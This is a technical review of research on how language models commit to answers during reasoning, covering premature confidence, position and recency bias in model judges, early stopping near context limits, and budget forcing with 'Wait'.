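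Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, tested whether early commitment is associated with flawed reasoning. They cut each reasoning chain at eleven evenly spaced points, from 0% to 100% of its length, and sampled several answers at each point. They measured confidence as the share of these answers that matched the model's final answer. They then computed a rank correlation between confidence and position in the chain, which is 1 if confidence rises at every step and near 0 if it has no trend. They classified chains that scored below 0.4 as prematurely confident, and used another model, o3-mini, to check the reasoning for flaws.

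On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, prematurely confident chains had 2.8 times as many flaws as other chains. The ratio was only 1.3 on law school admission questions and 1.1 on both GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MuSR. So premature confidence predicts flawed reasoning, but only weakly on most of these benchmarks.

The rank correlation can't distinguish a jump in confidence at the start of a chain from one at the end. If confidence is zero at the start and 100% at every later checkpoint, the correlation is 0.5, the same as if the jump came at the very end. A chain that settled on an answer within its first tenth therefore counts as gradual. Gai and colleagues also tried a score that gives more weight to early confidence, and it classified over 87% of chains the same way.

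The flaw counts are also noisy. One of their example questions is which idea a man who thinks of criminal justice as a computer program might *not* like. The model reasoned that he would probably favor "control model" and answered "manual". The researchers present this answer as contradicting the model's reasoning, but an idea he would favor is not one he would dislike, so the answer seems consistent and the flaw seems to be a false alarm.

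Training experiments give stronger evidence. Gai and colleagues trained a small model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. On a hard version, ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, reached 19.1% accuracy. Penalizing correct solutions that arrived at their answer too early raised accuracy by 24 percentage points, so early commitment was apparently lowering accuracy on this task.

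They also suggest that training can produce the habit because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior the model already shows, and on hard problems the model rarely reasons gradually towards a right answer. In a comparison of two puzzles where gradual reasoning was about equally useful, the model ended up less prematurely confident on the one where it had reasoned gradually more often early in training. This fits the explanation, but it is only one pair of puzzles.

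Premature confidence also rose with model size in three Qwen3 models not yet trained with reinforcement learning. The test used chemistry questions, though, and larger models may be confident early because they can recall more of the answers without reasoning. The pattern held when the researchers counted only correct answers, but that doesn't rule out recall, since recalled answers would also be correct.

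### When an early guess lengthens the reasoning

An early guess can also make a model reason for too long instead of stopping early. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models answer each question 64 times without reasoning, then compared these guesses with the answer each model reached by reasoning. On the competition problems of AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1's most common guess was right 3.3% of the time and its reasoned answer 76.7%, so the guess didn't decide the outcome. But reasoning chains were 21% to 43% longer for the half of the questions where the guesses differed most from the reasoned answer. On one simple question, a model whose guess was 2 correctly worked out that the answer was 3, then kept re-checking it.

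To test for a cause, the researchers deleted the question from the prompt as soon as a model reached its first reasoned answer. The reasoning after that point shrank by 31% to 53%, while accuracy hardly fell on some tasks and rose slightly on others. This shows that having the question in the prompt causes much of the re-checking, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the guess, because a model without the question also has nothing to check its answer against. In a more direct experiment, the researchers trained particular guesses into a model and found that wrong guesses lengthened its reasoning while right ones shortened it.

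*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) reports an apparently opposite result. On commonsense questions, when Mistral-7B was more confident in its direct answer, it wrote less reasoning, and that reasoning supported the same answer more often. This is a correlation in an older model that was not built for long reasoning. The two results are compatible if a strong guess usually biases the reasoning towards that guess, but the model checks more when the two do conflict. Nobody has tested this explanation on a single model with both measures.

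### A probe that found almost no early commitment

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, used much the same method as Datta and colleagues but got a very different result. Qwen 2.5-3B worked through 200 grade-school math problems, and Garcia cut off each solution after every step. The model was right on 1.5% of the problems with no reasoning, 2% after one step, 14% after two, 27% after three and 56% with the full solution. Garcia defines early commitment as the share of eventually correct answers that the model could already give after the first step. That share was 3.5% for the 3B model, or about four problems out of 112, and 4.1% for the 7B version.

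The task explains a good part of the difference in how early models commit. Datta and colleagues used the same probe on every task. At medium reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20b kept the same answer throughout on 50% of multiple-choice questions but only 8% of numeric ones. A random guess among four options will match the final answer a quarter of the time, while a random guess at a number almost never will. Grade-school math problems also need several calculations in order, and the last one usually depends on the others.

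Models also differ in how early they commit, as Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-20b did on the same questions. Garcia tested small models that write short solutions, while most of the high figures for early commitment come from models trained to reason at length. A long chain of reasoning has more room for text after the model has settled on an answer.

The probes also count different things. Garcia's measure includes only correct answers, so it would not count a model that settled on a wrong answer in its first sentence and kept it. It would exclude all the errors that Qwen3-8B repeated on MuSR. It also covers only the first step, even though the 3B model's accuracy after three steps was already nearly half its final accuracy. Datta and colleagues count any answer that stays the same, right or wrong. "Under 5%" and "most questions" can therefore both be correct.

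A token limit can make a model seem to commit to a wrong answer less often than it does. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) tests a model on whether to walk or drive to a car wash, where walking is wrong because the car has to get there. With thinking mode on and a limit of 4,096 tokens, the model gave the wrong answer in 85% to 100% of runs. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, thinking mode seemed to help, and the rate was 45% to 95% depending on the condition, but many of the apparently better runs had hit the limit before giving any answer.

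Anyone using such a probe should therefore report right and wrong early answers separately, compare them with the answer the model gives without reasoning, and count unfinished runs as a separate category. On multiple-choice questions, they should also account for answers that match by chance.

### Training under a token limit

Training can also teach a model to keep its reasoning short, and the evidence for this is causal. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at each problem, and developers usually cap the length of each attempt to save money. An attempt that hits the cap without an answer gets no reward, even if it was on the right track. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained three small open models this way in *Budget Internalization*, then tested them with much larger limits.

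After training with a cap of about 4,000 tokens, Qwen3.5-4B scored 34.8 percentage points higher than the original model on competition math when both had 4,000 tokens, but 30.2 points lower when both had 64,000. At the higher limit, the original model used an average of 27,300 tokens, while the trained one used about 5,000. All 18 main training runs showed the same reversal.

The researchers then changed one part of the training at a time, using a cap of about 8,000 tokens. The table gives accuracy on 60 competition problems.

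| Training of Qwen3.5-4B | 8,000-token limit | 64,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.2% | 78.8% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 50.4% | 56.5% |
| Same, on easier problems that rarely hit the cap | 20.7% | 72.0% |
| Same, ignoring attempts that hit the cap | 38.3% | 59.7% |
| Same, with an extra penalty for long attempts | 44.2% | 50.0% |
| Same, making capped attempts give an answer | 7.0% | 77.2% |
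| Same, with a strong pull towards the original model | 32.4% | 70.1% |
| Imitating its own naturally short solutions | 7.8% | 83.0% |
| Imitating solutions cut off at 4,000 tokens | 18.5% | 40.4% |

Most of these figures have a margin of error of around ten points, and each variant had only one training run, so only the large differences are informative. Making the model answer when it hit the cap removed nearly all the damage, along with the benefit at 8,000 tokens, so how the training scores unfinished attempts matters a great deal. In the last two rows, both sets of solutions were short and correct, but only the artificially shortened ones did harm. The damage therefore comes from examples in which the reasoning breaks off at a limit, not from short examples in general.

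Adding "Wait" to make the trained model continue did not restore its accuracy on the competition problems. The training had changed how the model reasoned as well as when it stopped. Because the same model gained nothing from continuing, those runs did not meet the test for premature termination.

A learned budget can also save many tokens with little loss of accuracy. On GPQA, the version trained with the 8,000-token cap used 4,560 tokens per question instead of 11,150, and at the largest limit it scored 2.2 points below the original. The experiments used models with four to five billion active parameters and didn't include web searching, so the size of the effect in a leading commercial agent is unknown. A developer usually can't find out what cap such a model trained under, but can run it with several limits and plot accuracy and length. If neither rises when the limit does, a larger budget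 won't help.

### Wrapping up as the context fills

Some models end tasks prematurely when they seem to be nearing their context limit. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes this behavior in Claude Sonnet 4.5, where it came to be called "context anxiety". Summarizing the earlier conversation to free up space was not enough to fix it because, as Anthropic explains in a post on harness design, the same agent continues after the summary and the behavior can persist. The harness instead had to clear the context completely and start a new agent with written notes on the state of the work.

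When Anthropic used the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, the habit was gone, and the resets had become "dead weight". This is a developer's account without published figures, and the two models differ in many ways, so we can't tell from it what removed the habit. It does show that a remedy built for one model can be useless for the next. Both models date from 2025, and the result for Opus 4.5 may not hold for later models.

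*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) measured how often six models failed at the Tower of Hanoi because they gave up on it as too long. The puzzle involves moving a stack of disks between pegs and takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks. A panel of language models looked for statements that the task was too long to complete, and the researchers counted a failure as anxiety-driven if the model gave up for that reason. Anxiety-driven failures made up 73.4% of all failures for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 66.3% for DeepSeek R1 and 41.6% for Kimi K2 Thinking, but only 10.7% for Sonnet 4.5.

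The low figure for Sonnet 4.5 doesn't contradict Anthropic's observation, because the puzzle starts with an almost empty context and Anthropic saw the problem near the end of long tasks. The figure is also a share of failures, so it doesn't measure how often the model gave up overall.

Igbinedion and colleagues think the models give up because they overestimate how many tokens they need. Models that voiced a worry about running out of tokens overestimated their use by about 24%, while the others underestimated it by 19%. However, the researchers asked for the estimate after the model had finished, so it may reflect the decision to give up instead of explaining it. The worry was also sometimes reasonable. The largest puzzles need 4,095 moves. At ten tokens a move, writing them out once takes about 41,000 tokens, and working them out beforehand could double that. The total would then exceed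 the lower end of the typical limits, which the researchers put at 60,000 to 128,000 tokens.

Agents that use tools also commit to answers early. *LOCA-bench* (2026), which tests agents as their context grows, describes models that become "impatient" and mistake partial evidence for a complete review. In one run, the agent fetched only the first page of results, which listed 100 products. A full context may have caused this, but the agent might also have a habit of stopping after one page regardless of context length. That habit would go unnoticed in a shop with fewer than 100 products, where reading one page would be a complete search.

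A developer can separate these explanations by giving a model the same half-finished task several times and changing only what the prompt says about the remaining space. If the model does more work when told it has more room, its estimate of the limit affects when it stops. If the statement makes no difference, the developer can keep the remaining work the same and vary how much irrelevant text comes before it. If the model stops sooner when there is more irrelevant text, it is reacting to the length of the context.

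## Testing whether late material gets too much weight

An agent that stops after one page of results has little to choose from. By the end of a longer run, its context may hold dozens of tool results and several candidate answers, and the model may rely too heavily on whatever came last.

People use "recency bias" for at least three effects. A model may favor an option or a document because it comes last in the prompt. It may copy the answer on the last line of a chain of thought, even when the steps above it lead to a different one. Or it may favor an answer it reached after more reasoning over one it reached earlier. Each effect needs its own test because a model can show one without another.

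| Effect | Test | Sign of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Order of options or evidence | Show the same items in both orders | The choice follows the position, not the item |
| Position of a stated answer | Change, move or remove the line that states it | The model's answer follows the line, not the steps |
| Preference for the later answer | Offer both answers without labels, each one first half the time | The model picks the later answer even when the earlier one is right |

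### Swapping the order

The swap test is simplest for a model used as a judge, which compares two answers and picks the better one. The tester shows the judge every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. Suppose, out of 100 pairs, a judge picks the same answer both times on 60, whichever answer comes first on 30, and whichever comes last on 10. Its verdict depends on the order for 40 pairs, and on those it favours the first answer more often than the last.

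A tester needs both figures because a judge that chose at random would also contradict itself on about half the pairs, but it would favor the first answer as often as the last. Repeating some pairs in the same order shows how much of the inconsistency is random.

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports the results of the swap test on four judges, with 1,200 pairs each. When the judges had to pick a winner, the share of verdicts that changed with the order ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1, which is about the rate expected from choosing at random.

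Where a tester can see or estimate the model's probabilities, a little algebra separates preference from position. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, do this for choices between two investment portfolios. Let v be the model's preference for one of the portfolios and p its preference for the first position, both measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities). The log-odds of choosing the first option are then

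v + p when that portfolio comes first, and −v + p when it comes second.

Half the difference between these two numbers is v, and half their sum is p. If v = 1 and p = 2, the model chooses the portfolio 95% of the time when it comes first and 27% when it comes second. The model prefers the portfolio, but the effect of position is large enough to reverse the choice.

Buchanan and Foster also offered twelve models two identical portfolios. They scored each model from 0, if it always picked the same label, to 1, if it split its choices evenly between the two. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.000 and GPT-4o 0.009, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.836. Six of the seven open models chose the first option more often.

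These scores look worse than they are because the models had to answer with a single letter and neither choice could be wrong. Once position was corrected for, all twelve models consistently ranked a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk above a worse one. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that position matters most when the candidates are close in quality. However, developers most need a judge in those same cases.

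### Do judges favor the last option?

In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) concluded that reasoning models give too much weight to late material. They gave five judges pairs of answers in which one was already labeled as better, and placed the better answer first or last. The table shows how often each judge picked the better answer in two of the paper's four datasets.

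| Judge | Emerton, better answer first / last | Orca, better answer first / last |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 60% / 85% | 71% / 82% |
| R1-70b (reasoning, built from Llama 3.3) | 61% / 72% | 73% / 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39% / 93% | 59% / 91% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90% / 65% | 76% / 73% |
| GPT-4o | 84% / 70% | 73% / 69% |

The researchers suggest that reasoning models treat the first answer as a step on the way to a conclusion and the last answer as the conclusion. But DeepSeek-V3 is not a reasoning model, and it leaned towards the last answer far more than R1 did. R1-70b leaned towards the first answer on Orca. DeepSeek's training could explain the pattern at least as well as reasoning does.

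Wang and colleagues also inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers, and the DeepSeek models favored the later one even more. They call this superficial reflection bias. The models may have learned that "wait" usually introduces a correction, in which case the effect isn't a bias towards late text as such. Either way, it should concern anyone who uses "wait" to force a model to continue.

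Whether the bias is toward early or late material also depends on the task. On chemistry questions with ten options, DeepSeek-V3 got 57% right when the correct option came first and 37% when it came last, which indicates a bias toward early options. R1's accuracy barely changed with position, at 92% and 91%. Telling DeepSeek-V3 to pay equal attention to every option changed its scores only to 60% and 38%.

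Other judges lean towards the first answer. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which could easily be chance.

*Tampered ML* (2026) tested more capable judges on a harder task, choosing between a sound machine-learning experiment and a version with a planted flaw. The judges often chose correctly in only one order, usually the one with the sound version first. Claude Opus 4.6 showed one of the clearest order effects. When it was right in only one order, its explanation for the right choice identified the planted flaw 92% of the time, which suggests it was finding the flaw rather than guessing. But whether it found the flaw, or gave it enough weight, depended on the order.

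The evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that a simple instruction to reason step by step reduced position bias, and that thinking models such as DeepSeek-V3.2 showed almost none. But DeepSeek-R1, which also reasons at length, still favored the last answer on Emerton and Orca, which record people's preferences. Reasoning may reduce the bias when a model can work out a correct answer, as R1 could in chemistry, but not when the choice is partly a matter of taste. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

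Theory also gives no reason to expect all models to favor the same part of a text. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, describes two opposing effects in the usual model design, and their balance can differ between models. Each token can draw only on the tokens before it, which over many layers gives early text more influence. Common methods of encoding position weaken the influence of distant text, which favors recent text.

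### Changing the last line

A model can give two documents equal weight and still copy the end of a chain of thought. Garcia tested for this copying by giving models worked solutions to grade-school math problems. The steps were correct, but the last line, "The answer is X", stated a wrong number. A model that relied on the last line would repeat that number instead of giving the answer the steps led to.

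Qwen 2.5-3B gave the right answer 97% of the time when the last line of the worked solution was right. When that line was wrong, the model gave the right answer 28% of the time and repeated the wrong number 63% of the time. Without the worked solution it got only 6% right, so it needed the steps. The result was similar when the model had written the steps itself.

| Model | Repeated the wrong answer | Gave the right answer |
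|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 63% | 28% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 98% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73% | 27% |
| Qwen3-14B | 48% | 52% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 30% | 39% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 1% | 94% |

The effect nearly disappears at 32 billion parameters, but the drop is less steep than the table suggests. Garcia used a more forceful wrong ending for Qwen 2.5-7B than for the 32B model. With the milder ending, Qwen 2.5 models repeated the wrong answer 59% of the time at 7B, 6% at 14B and 1% at 32B. The 100% figure also counts answers that repeated the wrong number with the opposite sign. Without those it would be 30%, though the model got none of the problems right.

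In another experiment, Garcia varied the steps and the last line separately, and the last line had a much larger effect than the steps. With a correct last line, Qwen 2.5-3B scored 100% when the steps were right and 95% when they were wrong. With a wrong last line, it scored 40% when the steps were right and 2% when they were wrong.

Tests of which part of a chain matters can overstate the importance of late reasoning if the chain includes a stated answer. When Garcia introduced errors into the last third of the solutions, the 3B model's accuracy fell from 97% to 21%. When Garcia removed the answer line first, the same kind of errors lowered accuracy only from 96% to 92%, so the model had been relying on the stated answer rather than the late reasoning.

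Moving the wrong answer gives the best evidence that its position matters. Qwen 2.5-7B repeated it 59% of the time when it came at the end of the solution, but only 2% when it appeared in a "Context" header before the question. However, the move also meant that the number was no longer presented as the solution's conclusion, which could also explain why the model repeated it less often.

Garcia leaves three explanations open. The model may have learned during instruction training that a final answer is authoritative, it may be completing a familiar format, or it may give recent text more weight. Instruction training can't be the whole explanation, because a version of Qwen 2.5-7B without that training followed the wrong line 90% of the time. A useful next test would keep "The answer is X" as the conclusion and add irrelevant text after it. If the model followed the line less as the added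 text got longer, recency would be the more likely cause.

A developer can prevent the copying by removing the answer line before passing a chain to another stage, but small models may need that line. On one version of the problems, replacing the line with a neutral sentence cut Qwen 2.5-7B's accuracy from 61% to 27%. The 32B model solved all 100 of its problems without the line.

### Choosing between an earlier and a later answer

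Shen and Yao tested how Qwen3-8B chooses between its own answers when they change during reasoning, which neither of the other tests covers. They recorded the model's answer partway through its reasoning, when its confidence was already high, and again at the end. When the two answers differed, they showed the model both without identifying which came first, and balanced the order in which they appeared.

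The model chose the later answer in 97.7% of cases on the short-story questions of MuSR and 95.1% on the academic questions of MMLU-Pro. It chose correctly in 93.8% and 96.2% of cases when only the later answer was right, but in just 0.0% and 6.7% when only the earlier answer was right. It gave its wrong choices a probability of nearly 100%, so a developer could not have caught them by looking for low confidence.

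Balancing the order rules out simple position bias. Suppose the model ignored the answers and picked the first position with probability q. The later answer comes first half the time and second half the time, so the model would choose it with probability

½q + ½(1 − q) = ½,

whatever q is. Even a model that always picked the last option would choose the later answer only half the time. To reach 97.7%, it must be reacting to something about the answers or the reasoning behind them.

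The percentages come from small samples of 43 disagreements on MuSR and 61 on MMLU-Pro. On MuSR, only the earlier answer was right in 18 cases and only the later one in 16. Always taking the later answer would therefore have been right in 16 of these 34 cases, and the model was right in 15 when asked to choose. On MMLU-Pro, each method was right in 26 of 41 such cases. Asking the model to choose was no better than always keeping the later answer.

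This experiment doesn't show recency bias in the strict sense, because nobody told the model which answer came later. It must have preferred some other feature that later answers tend to have. The model may have been agreeing with itself, since it normally ends up with the later answer and would probably give it again. Or it may have preferred the later answer because it came with a longer and more complete argument.

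The two arguments can differ a lot, as in one of Shen and Yao's examples, a question about the acceleration of a car coasting up a slope. The earlier reasoning stops before settling whether to split the acceleration into horizontal and vertical parts, and the model's answer at that point is wrong. In the later reasoning, the model calculates both parts and gets the right answer. Any sensible judge would choose the finished argument. In another example, however, the model finds the correct minimum value, 6, and then changes its answer to 7 because of a faulty argument about symmetry.

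To test these possibilities, Shen and Yao had three other models compare the full reasoning behind each answer and vote. The majority chose the later answer in 93.0% of cases on MuSR and 91.8% on MMLU-Pro, so Qwen3-8B's bias toward its own output doesn't fully explain the preference.

They then replaced the reasoning with summaries of about the same length and structure. The preference for the later answer fell to 69.8% and 61.7%, so length and presentation explain much of the preference. The remaining preference may be justified, or Qwen3-8B, which wrote the summaries, may have made its own final answer sound stronger.

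Equal summaries didn't clearly improve the choices. Accuracy rose from 47.1% to 50.0% on MuSR and fell from 73.2% to 65.0% on MMLU-Pro. The later answer was right more often on MMLU-Pro, so preferring it helped there. Removing a bias helps only if the judge has a better basis for choosing. Shen and Yao's own remedy avoids the comparison by having other models answer the question without seeing either candidate.

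### When early material has more influence

The same model can seem biased toward both its early and its late answers. Qwen3-8B kept most of its wrong direct answers on MuSR even after full reasoning, which looks like primacy bias. But when its answer changed during the reasoning, it almost never chose to return to the earlier one, as if it had a recency bias. These results are compatible because the choice experiment includes only runs in which the answer changed. A developer who tests only those runs will miss all the cases where the model kept its first answer throughout.

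Liao, Chen and colleagues argue in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* that the first step of a reasoning chain has an outsized influence on the result. They ran a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 64 times on each of 38 competition math problems, then had it answer from the first step of each run alone. The full run was right 79.7% of the time when that early answer was right, and 39.7% of the time when it was wrong.

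Easy problems explain part of this gap, since they produce both good first steps and right answers. But a gap of at least 33 points remained within each of three difficulty groups. The remaining gap still doesn't show a bias, since a model that starts with the right idea should do better even without one. The model also often recovered from a bad start, as the 39.7% shows.

Liao and colleagues therefore changed the first step directly. They took the conclusion of a correct run, removed the sentences that revealed the answer, and used the rest as the first step of a new run. In one version, they also changed any remaining mention of the correct number by 1 or 10. Accuracy fell from 94.8% to 28.5% for the 7B model, and from 100% to 78.7% for the much larger Qwen3-235B.

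The experiment shows that an early error can make a run fail, but not that early errors do more harm than late ones, because Liao and colleagues did not insert the same error later in the chain. The altered text was also a nearly complete solution, and it was the most recent reasoning in the context when the model resumed. The result could be due to primacy, recency, or a general tendency to accept a worked solution.

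*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) provides a cleaner test, using documents about contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. Each model first answered without any documents, then read one document that supported its answer and one that opposed it. All the models were more likely to keep their original answer if the supporting document came first. For Llama-3.1-70B the difference was 3.5%, much smaller than most of the order effects among Wang and colleagues' judges.

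Naphade also shows why testers should measure the effect of order rather than ask the model about it. On 200 questions, Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document would change its answer most if removed, then removed each document in turn to check. The model was right only 26% of the time.

### Separating lateness from length, format and repetition

Few published tests cover the models that developers now use for long runs. The swap tests include Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but newer models have replaced both. Garcia's answer-line tests stop at 32 billion parameters, and Shen and Yao used a model with only 8 billion when they tested how a model chooses between its own answers. Large models may well resist a wrong answer line, but the order effect in Opus 4.6 suggests that capability alone doesn't remove every form of the problem.

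A developer can run the missing tests on ordinary logs, starting with runs in which the model gave two different candidate answers and one was right. The earlier answer should be the right one in about half of these runs. Otherwise, a model that always picks the later answer may seem good at choosing between answers. The developer then has the model choose between the two answers and changes one feature at a time.

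Length and completeness need separate checks. Cutting both arguments to the same length removes the difference in length but can leave the earlier argument unfinished. A second model can rewrite each argument as a complete solution of equal length, without knowing which came first. If the preference for the later answer disappears, the original model was reacting to how the arguments looked. To check for a format effect, the developer can remove the answer line from both arguments or give both the same one.

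A model that keeps re-checking an answer states it again each time, so a late answer may appear ten times and an early one only once. This difference in repetition is easy to overlook. Naphade found that several paraphrases of one document changed models' answers more often than the same number of different documents did (69.8% versus 62.9% for Llama-3.1-70B). Stating each candidate answer the same number of times removes the advantage from repetition.

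None of these checks tests whether the model gives material more weight just because it comes later. To test that, the developer can randomly label one answer "first draft" and the other "revised answer". If the model follows whichever answer is labeled "revised", it is giving weight to lateness alone. With tool results, the developer can remove any step numbers that would reveal the original order, then shuffle the results without otherwise changing their text.

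The number of test cases matters as much as the design. With equal summaries, Shen and Yao's reviewers chose a correct earlier answer in 6 of 18 MuSR cases (33%). That is so few cases that the true rate could plausibly lie between about 13% and 59%. Testing 200 cases would reduce the margin of error to about 7 points either way.

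## Forcing a model to keep reasoning

Budget forcing is the best-studied way to make a model keep reasoning. One or a few extra rounds sometimes raise accuracy by a few points, but many rounds often lower it, at least in the small models that researchers have tested most. Forcing also produces later answers, which a model may choose over a correct earlier one.

### The algorithm

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, introduced budget forcing as a small change to how the harness runs the model:

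1. Let the model reason until it tries to produce the end-of-thinking token.
2. Suppress that token, so the model cannot move on to its answer.
3. Add the word "Wait" to the end of the chain of thought.
4. Let the model continue from there.
5. Repeat until the model has gone through a set number of rounds or used up its tokens, then let it answer.

In the paper's example, the model counts the r's in "raspberry", gets 2 and tries to stop. The harness adds "Wait", and the model rereads the question, counts again and answers 3.

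"Budget forcing" also refers to the opposite intervention, stopping the model's reasoning early. If a chain of thought reaches a maximum length, the harness inserts the end-of-thinking token and makes the model answer with the reasoning it has so far. Reported gains from budget forcing may come from either intervention.

### The original result

Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,029 questions and filtered them down to 1,000 that were hard, varied and cleanly formatted. A Google model, Gemini Flash Thinking, wrote the reasoning for each. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of these solutions correct, which the researchers accepted because they wanted to teach the process of reasoning. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on this set took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs and produced s1-32B.

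| Model | AIME 2024 (30 problems) | MATH500 (500 problems) | GPQA Diamond (198 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1-32B without budget forcing | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| s1-32B with budget forcing | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

Most of the improvement came from the training. On AIME, a math competition, budget forcing gained two more problems out of 30. Some of the other gains came from a cap of about 30,000 tokens, which rescued runs stuck in a loop, rather than from "Wait". With the cap alone, s1-32B scored 93.0% on MATH500 and 57.6% on GPQA. The AIME gains leveled off after six rounds, and suppressing the stop too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

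Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, argues that the s1 paper's best-known graph, which shows accuracy rising with the length of reasoning, slopes upward mostly because the reasoning was capped. A low cap makes the model answer before it has finished reasoning, so accuracy rises as the cap is raised. This shows that cutting reasoning short does harm, but not that extending it helps. Wu found that most of s1-32B's answers never changed over seven rounds of "Wait". After the fourth round, the score fluctuated because the model kept changing its answer to a single problem.

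Wu then gave four other models two rounds of "Wait" on AIME 2024.

| Model | Accuracy before / after one round / after two | Answer unchanged by round one | Round two repeats round one word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3% / 30.0% / 30.0% | 85% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.3% / 14.4% / 15.6% | 86% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 15.6% / 16.7% / 18.9% | 70% | 1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 77.8% / 77.8% / 77.8% | 99% | 56% |

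The figures average two or three runs, so the largest gain, 3.3 points for the 72B model, amounts to three more correct answers out of 90. The models often wrote something like "Let's re-check this" and then repeated the same solution. Wu tried two remedies that Muennighoff and colleagues had suggested for such loops, more random sampling and a penalty on repeated words. Sampling at a much higher temperature reduced the copying but cut the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from 13.3% to zero before any "Wait" was added. The penalty had little effect because the models repeated whole responses rather than single sentences.

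### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) made three models keep reasoning for many more rounds. The models had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and were all trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. On grade-school math, the smallest model scored 82.2% with its normal 385 tokens of reasoning. Its accuracy rose to 87.3% at 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980. Accuracy rose and then fell for all three models on all three math benchmarks.

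Another version of the experiment fixed the exact number of reasoning tokens, from 256 to 16,384. The harness added "Wait" whenever the model began to stop before the target, and ended the reasoning at the target. Accuracy generally fell as the target rose. These results are harder to interpret because the harness can cut the model off in the middle of a calculation.

Their explanation is that forcing makes a model's answers more varied without making them better. Imagine the answers as points on a line. They follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, centered at a distance d from the right answer. The reward is also a bell curve, centered on the right answer with standard deviation ρ. The average reward is then

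(1 / √(2πs²)) × exp(−d² / 2s²), where s² = σ² + ρ².

When d = 3 and ρ = 1, tightly bunched answers (σ = 0.5) earn an average reward of only 0.010, because almost none come near the right one. At σ = 2.8, many more do, and the average rises to 0.081. At σ = 10, the answers are too scattered, and it falls to 0.038. The reward peaks where s = d. If the answers already center on the right one, d is zero and any extra spread lowers the reward. By this account, forcing helps on questions the model consistently gets wrong and hurts on those it consistently gets right.

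The researchers found that answers did become more varied. They sampled several answers after each round and measured their entropy, which is zero when all the answers are the same. On grade-school math, entropy rose from 0.23 with normal reasoning to 2.79 at about 6,100 tokens.

This evidence does not establish Ghosal and colleagues' conclusion that the early gains are an illusion. Their statistical model assumes that the center of the answers never moves, which rules out the possibility that a language model finds and fixes a mistake, as one seems to do in the raspberry example. The statistical model also fits math poorly, because math answers don't earn partial credit for being close. A better test would sample many answers after each round and look at the most common one. If forcing only adds variety, the most common answer should stay the same. If it becomes right more often, the language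 model is correcting errors.

Their practical comparison is more convincing. Spending about 16,000 tokens on one forced chain lowered the smallest model's score on grade-school math by 11.8 points. Dividing the same budget among separate runs and taking a majority vote raised it by 10.1 points. At 385 tokens each, that budget covers about 41 runs. Before using many rounds of "Wait", it is worth comparing them with a majority vote that uses the same number of tokens.

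### Other retests

In *The Markovian Thinker*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) allowed up to 20 forced rounds within a limit of 32,000 tokens. They averaged accuracy over 128 answers per problem, so their results are much less noisy than those from a single pass through AIME's 30 problems. Each cell gives accuracy without forcing, then with it.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
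|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 29.3% / 24.6% | 23.6% / 19.9% | 33.9% / 33.4% | 19.2% / 17.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.4% / 50.1% | 40.5% / 35.1% | 50.7% / 47.8% | 37.9% / 36.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 68.9% / 70.2% | 52.8% / 52.6% | 55.6% / 56.8% | 51.5% / 51.9% |

The two smaller models lost accuracy on every test. On AIME 2024, the 1.5B model's accuracy fell steadily as the number of rounds increased and its average reasoning grew from about 17,000 to 25,000 tokens. The 14B model's accuracy stayed level or rose slightly, but this may not mean that larger models cope better with forcing. Nogueira, Sun and colleagues (2025) report in *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* that forcing left a 14B model's performance about the same on AIME 2025 and could make a 70B model perform worse. They give no figures for this comparison, so it is weak evidence.

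*SkillFactory* (2025) reports small average gains of 1.0 to 2.1 points for three differently trained versions of a model. Although forcing can start loops, some of the improvement came from breaking them. A model that was repeating the same thought sometimes moved on when the harness interrupted it.

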